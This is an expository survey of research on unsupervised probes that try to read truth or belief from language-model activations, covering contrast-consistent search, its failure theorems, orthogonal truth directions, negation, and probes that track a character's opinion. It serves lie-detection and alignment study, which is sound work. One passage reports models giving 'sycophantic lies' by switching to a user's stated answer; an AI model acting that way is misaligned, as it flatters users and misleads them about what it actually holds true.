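They think such a probe finds truth because truth has a logical structure that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". This is plausible at first sight. Changing a text's last word from "Yes" to "No", for instance, doesn't change whether the text mentions an animal. If few features reverse as truth does when the answer changes, a feature that reverses is probably truth or something close to it.

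### Two theorems

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't favour truth at all. Their first theorem is about any yes-or-no feature of the questions, however silly. Let h be 1 if a question has more than five words and 0 otherwise. Now imagine a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. Then:

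- consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0
- confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because one of the two is always 0
- averaged answer: [h + (1 − (1 − h))] / 2 = h

The loss is zero, the lowest possible value, and the probe answers yes exactly when a question has more than five words. It answers no to "Are cats mammals?", which has three. The proof assumes only that h is 0 or 1. Ten questions allow 1,024 patterns of yes and no, and each is the output of some probe with zero loss.

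A defender could reply that real probes never reach a loss of exactly zero, because the logistic function never outputs exactly 0 or 1. The second theorem deals with this. It starts from any probe at all and any pattern of answers that one would like to get instead. On the questions where the probe already gives the desired answer, leave its outputs alone. On the others, replace p⁺ by 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ by 1 − p⁻. The consistency term becomes

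[(1 − p⁺) − p⁻]² = [1 − p⁺ − p⁻]²

which equals the old term, since squaring removes the sign. The averaged answer changes from, say, 0.85 to 0.15, so the verdict flips (leaving aside exact ties at 0.5).

The confidence term needs a repair first. In its original form it is small when an output is near 0 but not when an output is near 1. Flipping 0.9 and 0.2 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which would lower the term from 0.04 to 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as an accident of the formula, because nothing about belief favours low numbers, and they replace the term with

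min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

Flipping only reorders the four numbers in the brackets, so the term stays the same. For our pair, the term is 0.1² = 0.01 and the total loss is 0.02, both before and after flipping. We can therefore convert any probe into one with any other pattern of answers and exactly the same loss.

This is Lewis's argument about Karl, with the loss in place of expected utility. Coherence is a relation among the answers, and a suitable swap preserves it.

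The theorems show that these rival probes exist. They don't show that training ever finds one, or that a linear probe can express it. A function that answers correctly about cats and wrongly about whales may be easy to define and still correspond to no direction in the model's activations. Farquhar and colleagues say this themselves. In practice it matters a great deal, because if linear probes could express hardly any of the rivals, CCS might work well despite the theorems. (Fabien Roger had already found many different probes that combined low loss with high accuracy.)

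### Can a linear probe express the rivals?

Suppose both texts in a contrast pair end with the same random word, "Banana" or "Shed", after the answer "positive" or "negative". CCS can't use a direction that only tracks the word, because it would give both texts the same output. To track the word and still obey the negation rule, a probe must give a high output to "positive. Banana" and "negative. Shed" and a low output to the other two combinations. This pattern is an exclusive or (XOR) of the answer and the word, so neither one alone determines the output.

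A linear probe can't build an exclusive or out of the two separate features. Suppose each feature is coded as 0 or 1, and the probe's score is w₁a + w₂b + c. Then the scores for (0,0) and (1,1) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the scores for (0,1) and (1,0). An exclusive or requires the first two scores to be below the threshold and the last two above it, but then the sums would differ. So the probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. It can do better only if the model itself has computed the combination and stored it along a further direction.

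Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, suggested in an online discussion that models often represent the exclusive or of two features, even when the combination has no obvious use. Sam Marks, of Marks and Tegmark, thought this very unlikely and tried to refute it, reporting the results in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. Marks took statements about which countries cities are in, half of them containing "not", and randomly put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. A linear probe on the activations of LLaMA-2-13B could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although the model has no obvious use for this information. Probes did as well on exclusive ors in texts that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed". Marks concluded that Shah had been right.

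When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the separate features were still readable but the combination was not, so training produces the combination. The finding may not be general, though. One commenter tried a different model with Amazon reviews and got at most 75% on the exclusive or, which is no better than a probe without access to the combination. Marks also found that the activations vary much less along the combined direction than along the directions for "Alice" and "not".

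This closes part of the gap that the theorems leave. A linear probe can express at least some absurd rivals, though nobody has shown that it can express every pattern of answers. Nor can we rule out a feature because it is an exclusive or, since truth is one here too. "The sentiment is positive" is true when the last word matches the review's sentiment and false when it doesn't. If truth is easier to find than other combinations, it must be because the model represents it more prominently, which would have to be tested by experiment.

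### Banana and Shed

Farquhar and colleagues ran that experiment with IMDb film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They put each review in a pair of texts, one stating that its sentiment was positive and the other that it was negative. CCS and two other methods that use no labels classified the reviews well from these prompts. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs, and "Shed" to the rest.

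Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. The two other methods now sorted the reviews by the random word. CCS gave different results depending on the random starting point of its training. Over 50 runs, a substantial number of its probes predicted the random word with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the model still represented their sentiment. The methods without labels had found a feature with which the activations varied more than they did with sentiment.

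The effect varied with the dataset and the model. On a dataset of article topics, the two other methods mostly still found the right answers, and a model further trained to follow instructions was more resistant. Burns and colleagues also kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten, whereas Farquhar and colleagues report all 50. By the first theorem, though, the lowest loss doesn't identify the run that found the truth.

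The experiment matters for interpreting CCS, even though real datasets don't have words like "Banana" inserted at random. A model's opinion of a film review shouldn't depend on whether a researcher has added a random noun. If a method detects sentiment until the nouns are added and then detects the nouns instead, its earlier result was evidence about what varied most in the data, which happened to be sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues got similar results when they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice instead of a random word.

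Their test with ordinary prompts is harder to interpret. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, and found that CCS and the other methods did better on Chinchilla when the prompt began with an instruction to take each question literally and avoid popular myths. They argue that such an instruction shouldn't affect a method that detects knowledge. But CCS can find a judgement only if the model makes one, and perhaps the instruction led the model to judge whether the answers were true. If so, the result shows that accuracy depends on the prompt, but not that the method is at fault.

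### Was it consistency that did the work?

One of the two other methods is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. Burns and colleagues had included a version of it in their own paper. They subtracted the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation in each pair, took the direction in which these differences varied most, and divided the questions by which side of zero they fell on. This averaged 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS, although it imposes no rule about probability or negation. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with noticing how small the difference is.

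They also checked how often the two methods give the same answer. Two unrelated methods that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. In every case they tried, CCS and principal component analysis agreed more often than this calculation predicts. That is weak evidence by itself, because two sound methods would also tend to fail on the same hard questions, but together with the nearly equal accuracy it suggests that CCS's special loss adds little.

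Negation may still have played a part, because both methods use contrast pairs, which put some of the logic into the data before either method begins. Subtracting one half of a pair from the other removes whatever the halves have in common.

An example with made-up numbers shows why the two methods end up in the same place. Let the activations have two dimensions, the first for "Banana" against "Shed" (in the combined form that reverses within a pair) and the second for truth. The "Yes" activation of some question is (2, 0.5) and the "No" activation is (−2, −0.5). We compare two probes whose directions have length 1:

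| Direction | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the random word | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.014 |
| (0, 1), truth | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.143 |

Both directions are perfectly consistent. The confidence term is ten times smaller for the random word only because the activations are more spread out along that direction. Principal component analysis would select that direction for the same reason. A longer θ would bring the loss for either direction close to zero, but training starts with a short θ and stops after a fixed number of steps, so the direction with more spread has an advantage.

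Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, confirmed this by removing each term in turn. They used Llama-2-7b and five datasets on which CCS scores between 87% and 100%. Accuracy was still between 81% and 100% with the confidence term alone, but fell to between 60% and 70% with the consistency term alone. It stayed low even when they prevented the trivial solution that outputs 0.5 everywhere. They also measured the directions and found that the confidence term pulls the probe towards the leading principal components.

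Schouten and Bloem therefore propose looking for relative consistency, meaning directions along which the sum of a pair's two projections is small compared with the projections themselves. Finding these directions is an eigenproblem, a standard problem in linear algebra, and solving it gives a ranked list of directions with a score for each. If one score stands out, the dataset has probably isolated a single feature.

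On COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, two directions had scores that stood out. The top direction tracked sentiment. For example, one item describes a man cutting into a queue and offers "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him" as what happened next. The direction gave a high value to the first and a low value to the second, and it did the same for other pairs of unpleasant and pleasant events. The second direction predicted the correct answers with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run. So two directions obeyed the negation rule on the same data, and the more consistent one didn't track truth. The list is useful because it reveals the rival direction, but a person had to inspect the first direction to see what it meant, and labels were needed to recognise the second.

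### What later methods changed

CCS is now mainly of historical interest as a way of finding beliefs, although *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still treats the output of such a probe as the model's internal estimate of truth. Some researchers kept the probe and improved the data or the constraints. Schouten and Bloem describe one successor, by Nora Belrose and others, that also requires a probe to give the same output for paraphrases. Another, by Walter Laurito and others, clusters the activations and normalises each cluster separately, which removes some distracting features and raises accuracy.

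Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave up the probe. Burns is one of the authors. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches directly for a set of true-or-false labels for the questions, and gives each set the score

U = α × P − I

where I is the number of logical contradictions among the labels and α sets the balance between the two parts. P measures mutual predictability: hide each label in turn, ask the pretrained model to predict it from all the other labelled examples, and add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives. If the model gives each of three labels a probability of 0.9, P is 3 × ln 0.9 = −0.32. If the labels look random to the model and each gets 0.5, P is −2.08.

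The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if U goes up. Sometimes it keeps a change that lowers U, to avoid getting stuck early.

Logic matters much less here than in CCS. Rules such as "two different answers to a question cannot both be true" mainly block useless solutions like labelling everything "true". Mutual predictability mostly determines the labels, favouring those that the model can identify as examples of one concept. On TruthfulQA and on checking solutions to school mathematics problems, training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones. Wen and colleagues also tested the method on identifying which of two blog posts a man had written. It reached 80% accuracy, while people managed about 60%, so the method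 can recover something that a model detects better than people do.

However, its limits are similar to those of CCS. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the Sun and tested whether the method could pick the better poem of each pair by that standard. It did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the Sun. This confirms that the method finds whichever concept the model uses most readily for the examples, which may not be the one the researcher had in mind. That isn't a flaw if the goal is to find the model's own concepts.

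*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a mathematical account of what such methods do. It defines the coherence of a set of labels as their joint probability under the model. Less probable sets take more bits to describe, so a set with probability 1/8 takes three bits and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Maximising coherence therefore means choosing the labels with the shortest description under the pretrained model. This can break the ties in Farquhar's theorems, because two equally consistent sets of labels usually differ in description length. The approach resembles Lewis's appeal to natural properties, except that the model's training determines what is natural. It is a reasonable way to find a concept the model has, but it is much less clear that it will find the model's belief. Labels that match what people commonly say may have an equally short description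 under a model trained on what people say.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both generations of methods on data with more realistic distractions than "Banana". In one dataset of politicians' statements, the prompt clearly asked whether each statement was true, but most methods sorted the statements by political leaning. Another dataset combined correct and incorrect mathematics solutions with political value judgements, on which a sensible method should be unsure. A cheaper relative of Wen's method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Some combinations of methods did better on some tests, but none did reliably well on all of them. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures would go unnoticed in practice, because there would be no correct answers to check against.

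Farquhar and colleagues had expected something like this. They thought methods with more consistency rules would eliminate distractions like "Banana", which has no sensible relation to "and" or "or". But a feature that records what some person believes would also obey those rules, as long as the person is fairly coherent. In *Discussion* (2023), a post accompanying their paper, they gave a 70% probability that consistency methods in general would not be directly helpful for alignment, and over 95% for CCS.

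Burns replied to this worry that a model may have only a few truth-like features, in which case one could list them all and then work out which one represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because keeping track of what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps predict internet text. Burns may be right about any single prompt, since a model has little reason to represent a celebrity's view of a question unless the text mentions the celebrity. But the assistant's view and common opinion are useful on almost every prompt, so even a short list would probably include the candidates that are hardest to tell apart.

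## If many directions fit the data, do they disagree about anything?

Burns's hope of listing all the truth-like features in a model depends on how many there are. Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, counted directions instead, and found at least 20 that separated true answers from false ones about equally well. Several of these directions could track the same feature. Their number makes it harder to pick out the model's own belief only if they sometimes classify the same answer differently.

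### Roger's repeated search

Roger used UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, which was trained only to predict the next token. Roger kept only the datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy, so that each model clearly had the relevant information.

Using an idea from Nora Belrose, Roger ran CCS for 20 rounds, requiring each new direction to be orthogonal (at a right angle) to all the earlier ones. With probes trained on all the datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. The drop was especially small on UnifiedQA, where the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%.

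On datasets where CCS was accurate, though, ten runs from different starting points gave roughly the same direction. Roger measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposite ones. CCS mostly finds the other directions when it isn't allowed to reuse the first.

Roger also tested untrained, random directions, which averaged about 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Part of that accuracy comes from keeping the better of each probe's two readings, so none scores below 50%. Burns wrote in a comment on the post that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors, and that random directions can only do so well if the difference between true and false is prominent in the activations.

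The trained probes were less coherent than their accuracy suggests. On new questions, their CCS loss sometimes exceeded 0.2, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text. They often gave high outputs to both "Yes" and "No", or low outputs to both, but the right answer usually got the higher output, which made the verdict correct. A direction can therefore sort answers well while failing the consistency condition that is meant to let CCS recognise belief.

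Burns accepted that many directions were accurate, but doubted that they were functionally different. If two clusters of points are far apart, many planes with different tilts fit between them, and all of these planes divide the points the same way. A linear probe is such a plane, and its direction is perpendicular to the plane. With a thousand dimensions to tilt in, 20 mutually orthogonal directions could all divide the statements the same way.

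When a plane can separate the two groups perfectly, a longer probe vector always lowers the training loss, so no finite vector minimises it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) points out, with examples, that different optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a probe during training) may then settle on quite different directions. So two researchers with the same activations and labels can get different directions because they used different software settings.

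Roger measured how accurate each probe was, but not how often the probes agreed. If one probe is right 92% of the time and another 91%, they could agree on anywhere from 83% of the questions, if they never make the same mistake, to 99%, if their mistakes overlap as much as possible. The probes would be nearly equivalent at 99% but not at 83%, so Roger's results fit Burns's guess but don't confirm it.

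### Two entries, one feature or two

Roger then removed a different direction, the one from the average false activation to the average true one, by subtracting each activation's component along it. The accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels fell to about 50%. This single direction had carried everything a linear probe could use, although CCS had not found it.

Burns took this to suggest that there was functionally just one truth-like feature. Others in the discussion replied that the result is mainly a fact about linear algebra. Subtracting the component along the difference between the averages for true and false statements makes those averages equal, so every linear probe then gives both groups the same average score. One commenter built artificial data with two separate dimensions that each predicted the label, removed the difference between the averages, and found that no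 linear probe could do well any more. Roger agreed that the result wasn't specific to neural networks, but noted that linear probes don't always fail after the subtraction. A few extreme points can shift an average a long way, so a probe may still separate most of the points even when the averages are equal.

In a toy case from the same discussion, every true statement is at (1, 1), every false one is at (−1, −1), and the threshold is zero.

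- The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, and each classifies every statement correctly.
- Removing (1, 0) leaves the points at (0, 1) and (0, −1), so (0, 1) still works perfectly.
- The difference between the averages is (2, 2). Removing that direction sends all the points to (0, 0), and nothing remains to classify.
- A random direction (a, b) gives a + b for true statements and −(a + b) for false ones. Unless a + b is zero, it is perfect too, once one has chosen the right sign.

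This reproduces Roger's main results in an idealised form. The first direction classifies a new statement with activation (1, −1) as true, while the second classifies it as false.

Whether such an activation ever occurs depends on what the two entries represent. They may be two copies of one feature. In a version Alex Mennen described in the comments, each entry is the same quantity plus a little independent noise, so orthogonal directions carry almost exactly the same information and (1, −1) never occurs. Or the first entry may track truth and the second common opinion, and the researcher may have used only statements on which common opinion is right. In that case, "Human beings have exactly five senses", which is false but widely believed, would be at (−1, 1).

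Every measurement in the list comes out the same in both cases. So neither the 20 directions nor the collapse after removing the mean difference shows whether there are many candidates for the model's belief or only one. Testing whether the directions disagree on new examples would settle it.

A measure used by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, captures this better than the angle between two directions. For directions u and v it is

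uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each pair of entries varies together. This is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test statements. Here it is for (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the toy case, with equal numbers of each kind of point:

| Share of statements at (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | Cosine similarity | Correlation of scores | Same verdict |
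|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 10% | 0 | 0.8 | 90% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The angle between the two directions stays the same, but they go from equivalent to unrelated as the data change. Ying and colleagues trained probes on one kind of data and tested them on another. The correlation measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well the probes did, while cosine similarity accounted for 56%. This isn't very surprising, since a probe whose scores closely match those of a good probe must also be good. But the result means that an angle alone is weak evidence for or against equivalence.

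### The word "not"

Negated statements correspond to the missing points in the toy case. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may represent how closely two things are associated as well as whether a statement is true. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated whether the sentence containing them is true or false.

| Statement | Truth | Close association |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing is in China | 1 | 1 |
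| Beijing is in Poland | −1 | −1 |
| Beijing is not in Poland | 1 | −1 |
| Beijing is not in China | −1 | 1 |

A probe trained on the first two rows can use either column. On the last two rows, the columns always disagree.

Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations of LLaMA-2-13B for statements of both kinds. In early layers, the line from false to true statements pointed one way for the statements without "not" and the opposite way for those with it. In later layers the two lines were orthogonal, and later still they pointed the same way. To see how this could happen, let the model represent truth with strength a and association with strength b. The line from false to true is (2a, 2b) without "not" and (2a, −2b) with it, so the cosine similarity between the two lines is

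(a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

The cosine of the angle between the two lines is −0.8 if association is three times as strong as truth, 0 if they are equally strong, and 0.8 if truth is three times as strong. So the angle may shrink from about 143 degrees to about 37 while the truth direction stays fixed. Model size has a similar effect. True and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in the 13-billion-parameter model, but along a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter one.

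*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured the disagreement directly in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. The score was the probability that a random true statement gets a higher value than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. A direction fitted to statements without "not" scored 0.981 on new statements without "not" and 0.079 on negated statements. A direction built from both kinds scored 0.954 on negated statements. The two directions are clearly not equivalent in Burns's sense.

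Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had explained such reversals with two directions. One tracks truth whether or not the sentence contains "not", and the other reverses when it does. A lie detector that accounts for both detected lies in more realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, against 79% for ordinary logistic regression and 73% for CCS, according to Bürger's summary of *Truth is universal* (2024). Schouten and Bloem's eigenproblem method found three orthogonal directions in Llama-2. The first separated true sentences from false ones, the second showed whether the sentence would be true without any "not", and the third whether it contained a "not".

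The rival direction is a more serious problem at some layers than at others. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on plain statements about cities. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements but scored close to 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers they did well on both. The reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7, against about 10% for the general one. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third, and after that the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues therefore think the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing.

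Some probes don't have this problem. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that adding negation didn't affect how well its probes separated true from false, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation. On this evidence, a researcher who uses a capable model, chooses a middle or late layer and includes negated statements in the training data can usually tell truth from association.

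That rules out one alternative whose behaviour we can predict. A reader asked Bürger whether the general truth direction might be a combination of narrower features that could diverge on other kinds of text. Bürger replied that the direction had still worked on new topics and new types of statement, but that nobody can test every possible change.

### Different subjects, different directions

Beyond negation, researchers disagree about whether one direction tracks truth across subjects and tasks. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue that it does not. They had models answer questions from seven datasets, including trivia, biology and school mathematics, and trained a probe on each to predict whether the answers were correct. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Probes transferred well between trivia datasets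 but poorly between trivia and mathematics. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found even less overlap, with no pair of tasks above 0.31 in any of five models.

Both studies concern whether the model's own answers are correct, which is not quite the same as whether a statement it reads is true. A probe could predict correct answers by detecting easy questions, and what makes a biology question easy may have little to do with what makes an arithmetic question easy.

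Ying and colleagues got a more encouraging result with statements that were true or false by definition, as empirical fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or (more loosely) as ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the other four. They also found five mutually orthogonal directions that each did well on every kind of data they had, which repeats Roger's result on much more varied material. After removing the general directions, they found others that worked for one kind of statement and were near chance on the rest. They conclude that general and specialised directions coexist.

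The general directions may be less unified than they look. Suppose that trivia statements separate along (1, 0), with nothing in the second entry, and mathematical statements along (0, 1), with nothing in the first. The direction (1, 1) then classifies both perfectly, though the model has no feature common to the two. Azizian and colleagues in fact found that simply adding up their seven probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks, and only slightly worse than having a separate probe for each. So a probe that works everywhere doesn't establish that the model represents truth in one way everywhere. (Whether a belief has to be represented in one way everywhere is a further question.)

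A direction can fail on new material by giving no information, with a score near 0.5, or by giving the opposite verdict, with a score near 0. Most failures across subjects are of the first kind. For example, Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on these, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The first probe is little use on long lists, but its results there don't imply that the model has a contrary belief. An interpreter can use one direction for trivia and another for counting without contradiction, but has to choose between truth and association.

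One of Ying and colleagues' tests is harder to classify. They asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a user with relevant expertise had stated an answer. They call the cases in which the model switched to the user's answer sycophantic lies. Probes trained on the five kinds of statement scored only about 0.55 at telling these cases from those where the model kept its original answer. If the model still represented its first answer as true, a good truth probe should have detected the switch. But the expert may have persuaded the model, and then there was no lie to detect. A probe trained on all the data together did detect the switches, so the model's activations do contain information that distinguishes the two groups. However, that probe was trained on labels based on the assumption that the model believes its first answer.

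Instructions can change the direction too. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and trained new probes. For simple facts, the new directions were almost orthogonal to the old ones. That could be harmless, as the toy case shows, so they also tested the old probes on the new activations. Performance dropped sharply at some layers. A truth direction found while the model is only reading a statement may not work when the model is asked to judge it.

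### Same verdicts, different effects

Two directions that always classify statements the same way can still have different effects when a researcher adds them to the model's activations, which is called steering. Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of false statements along a probe's direction and checked whether the model then labelled the statements as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model was as confident as it is about true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on plain city statements, the difference between the average activations of true and false statements had an effect of 0.77 and the logistic regression direction had an effect of 0.13, although the two kinds of probe classified about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the effects were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

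This gives some reason to prefer the first direction in the smaller model, since the model's later layers evidently use it. But a direction can have an effect without tracking truth. Marks and Tegmark also fitted a direction to nonfactual text that ended in a likely or an unlikely word. It predicted truth poorly on many datasets, yet its effect in the smaller model was 0.70. When Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model, most of the specialised directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers, while the general truth direction slightly reduced it.

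Steering doesn't single out one direction either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) starts from the fact that adding a small vector v to the activations changes the model's output by roughly Jv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive each output is to each activation. If J times another vector is zero, adding that vector to v leaves Jv unchanged, so the output stays roughly the same. For example, suppose there are two activations and the output depends only on their sum. Then adding (2, −1) has the same effect as adding (−1, 2), because both sum to 1, although their cosine similarity is −0.8.

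They found a similar case in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two methods of extracting a direction for positive sentiment gave vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54, but the resulting texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations in measured sentiment. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the difference would also be small if neither vector had much effect. The mathematical argument is also limited because J changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that makes no difference on one prompt may make a difference on another.

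## Can a probe report a character's opinion instead of the model's?

Two directions that classify the same statements differently may track the opinions of two different people, and consistency rules do little to rule out a direction that tracks a character's opinion instead of the model's. To test whether methods that use no labels would pick up such an opinion, Farquhar and colleagues wrote an invented character called Alice into the prompts of two experiments.

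### Alice's view of a film

The first experiment used the same film reviews and the same Chinchilla model as the test with "Banana" and "Shed". The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on the sentiment of reviews, whose answers everyone agrees with and copies. It then gave the review and Alice's verdict, which was "Alice thinks it is positive" in a random half of the prompts and "Alice thinks it is negative" in the others. It ended with the question "What do you think?" and an answer, which was "I think it is positive" in one text of each contrast pair and "I think it is negative" in the other.

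Alice's verdicts were random, so a probe that returned them would be right about the reviews only half the time. CCS, principal component analysis and a clustering method all predicted her verdict accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. Different runs of CCS gave similar results here, whereas in the "Banana" test they had found different features. A plot of the activations showed two large groups, one for each of Alice's verdicts, with a smaller division by sentiment within each group. So the model still represented the sentiment, and a probe trained with labels could still detect it.

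Farquhar and colleagues mostly found the same pattern on two other datasets, at other layers of Chinchilla and in a smaller model, T5-11B. In a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions, one mention of Alice's verdict had little effect, but after five mentions the methods usually found her view.

These probes may detect only whether two words match, rather than Alice's opinion. Each text has the word "positive" or "negative" in two places, once in Alice's verdict and once at the end. The researchers point out in a footnote that a much simpler feature, whether the two words match, would produce the same results.

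| Alice's verdict | Last word | Do the words match? | Would Alice agree with the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | yes | yes |
| positive | negative | no | no |
| negative | positive | no | no |
| negative | negative | yes | yes |

The last two columns are identical. Suppose a probe outputs 1 when the words match and 0 when they don't. If Alice's verdict is positive, p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0, so the averaged answer is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, which means "positive". If her verdict is negative, p⁺ is 0 and p⁻ is 1, so the averaged answer is 0. This probe only detects repeated words, but it returns Alice's verdict every time with zero loss, and it needs no information about who Alice is or what she thinks.

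The probe could also agree with Alice because it tracks how well the last word fits the text. The prompt says everyone copies Alice, so the person who says "I think it is" will probably copy her too, and "positive" is the most likely next word after she gives a positive verdict. Giving her opinion in other words, such as "Alice would gladly see it again", would test whether the probe depends on matching words, but her opinion and the likely answer would still be the same. To separate those two, the prompt would also have to leave out the claim that everyone copies her.

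### Alice and the companies

In the second experiment Alice never states a view on the text in question, so a matching detector has nothing to compare the answer with. The task is to choose which of two topics a short text is about. The prompt begins with three worked examples, one about an album and two about companies. In the ordinary version Alice answers all three correctly. In the modified version she gets the album right and both companies wrong, and the prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "Company" even when that is the right answer. The prompt ends with a fourth text, followed by "Alice says" and one of the two choices.

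Half of the test texts were about companies and the other half about thirteen other topics. CCS separates texts into two groups without identifying which is "true", so Farquhar and colleagues assigned the labels using only the texts on other topics. Otherwise, a probe that matched Alice's opinions about companies might have had its labels reversed and been counted as correct.

On Chinchilla, almost half of the 50 CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer about companies, while the rest mostly gave the right one. The probes differed only in their random starting values. All of them did fairly well on the other topics, so the wrong answers weren't caused by generally bad probes. The two other methods mostly gave the right answer about companies, although a plot of the activations also showed a visible grouping by Alice's answer.

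The effect did not appear in the two T5 models. The one trained to follow instructions classified everything accurately, whether or not the prompt included the anti-capitalist Alice. In the other, CCS seemed to detect only whether a text was about a company, whichever prompt the researchers used. So the evidence that a probe can pick up an unstated view comes from about half the runs of one method on one model.

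It is also unclear what counts as Alice's view in this experiment. Each text ends with a sentence about what Alice says. When the topic is a company and the choices are "Company" and "Animal", the sentence in which Alice picks "Animal" is true, because that is what she would say, so a perfect truth probe applied to that sentence should agree with her. The probes that count as mistaken may therefore have correctly classified a different claim. Alice isn't mistaken about companies either, since according to the prompt she recognises a company but refuses to say so. Probes that agree with her answer are tracking what she says rather than what she presumably believes, which is the correct topic.

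Both experiments concern a speaker whom the model represents, and neither prompt tells the model to be Alice. In the first, a speaker called "I" gives the answer, and Alice is an expert whose opinion is mentioned. In the second, a narrator reports what she says. The results therefore don't settle whether a model's own representation of truth changes when it adopts a character, which the case of historical figures tests better. They do show that one added sentence can change what a search without labels finds, even though the correct answer remains readable.

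Canavan and colleagues tried the same idea in 2026 with mathematics problems and a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem and had a character in the prompt agree with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. Adding punctuation to a random solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense changed it by less than two. So a character's agreement disturbs the methods more than an arbitrary change to the text does. This doesn't show that the methods had found the character's opinion, because a feature such as "somebody has endorsed this" would have the same effect.

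### How many believers does a model represent?

If a probe can find Alice's opinion, it matters how many other characters' opinions it could find. Burns's 2022 plan was to list a model's truth-like features and then pick out the model's own belief. The search would find one feature, then look for others uncorrelated with it until the list was complete. This plan assumed that a model would consistently represent only a few such features.

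Burns thought that choosing the model's own belief from the list would usually take between one and three bits of information. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and each answer can halve the number of remaining candidates, so three bits are enough to pick one from eight. Burns added that needing even ten bits, enough for 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.

Burns considered three main candidates for whose beliefs a probe might find: a human, a superhuman system that is honest, and one that is not. Robert Huben doubted that the list would be so short, because language models are very good at role-play. He replied that a model able to capture much of the variety of human opinion might have hundreds of candidates, including an anarcho-syndicalist superhuman and a banal liberal one. They would disagree in complicated ways, and the majority might be wrong. Huben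 allowed that the model's own knowledge might give a stronger signal than the others, but he wanted to see an experiment that showed it.

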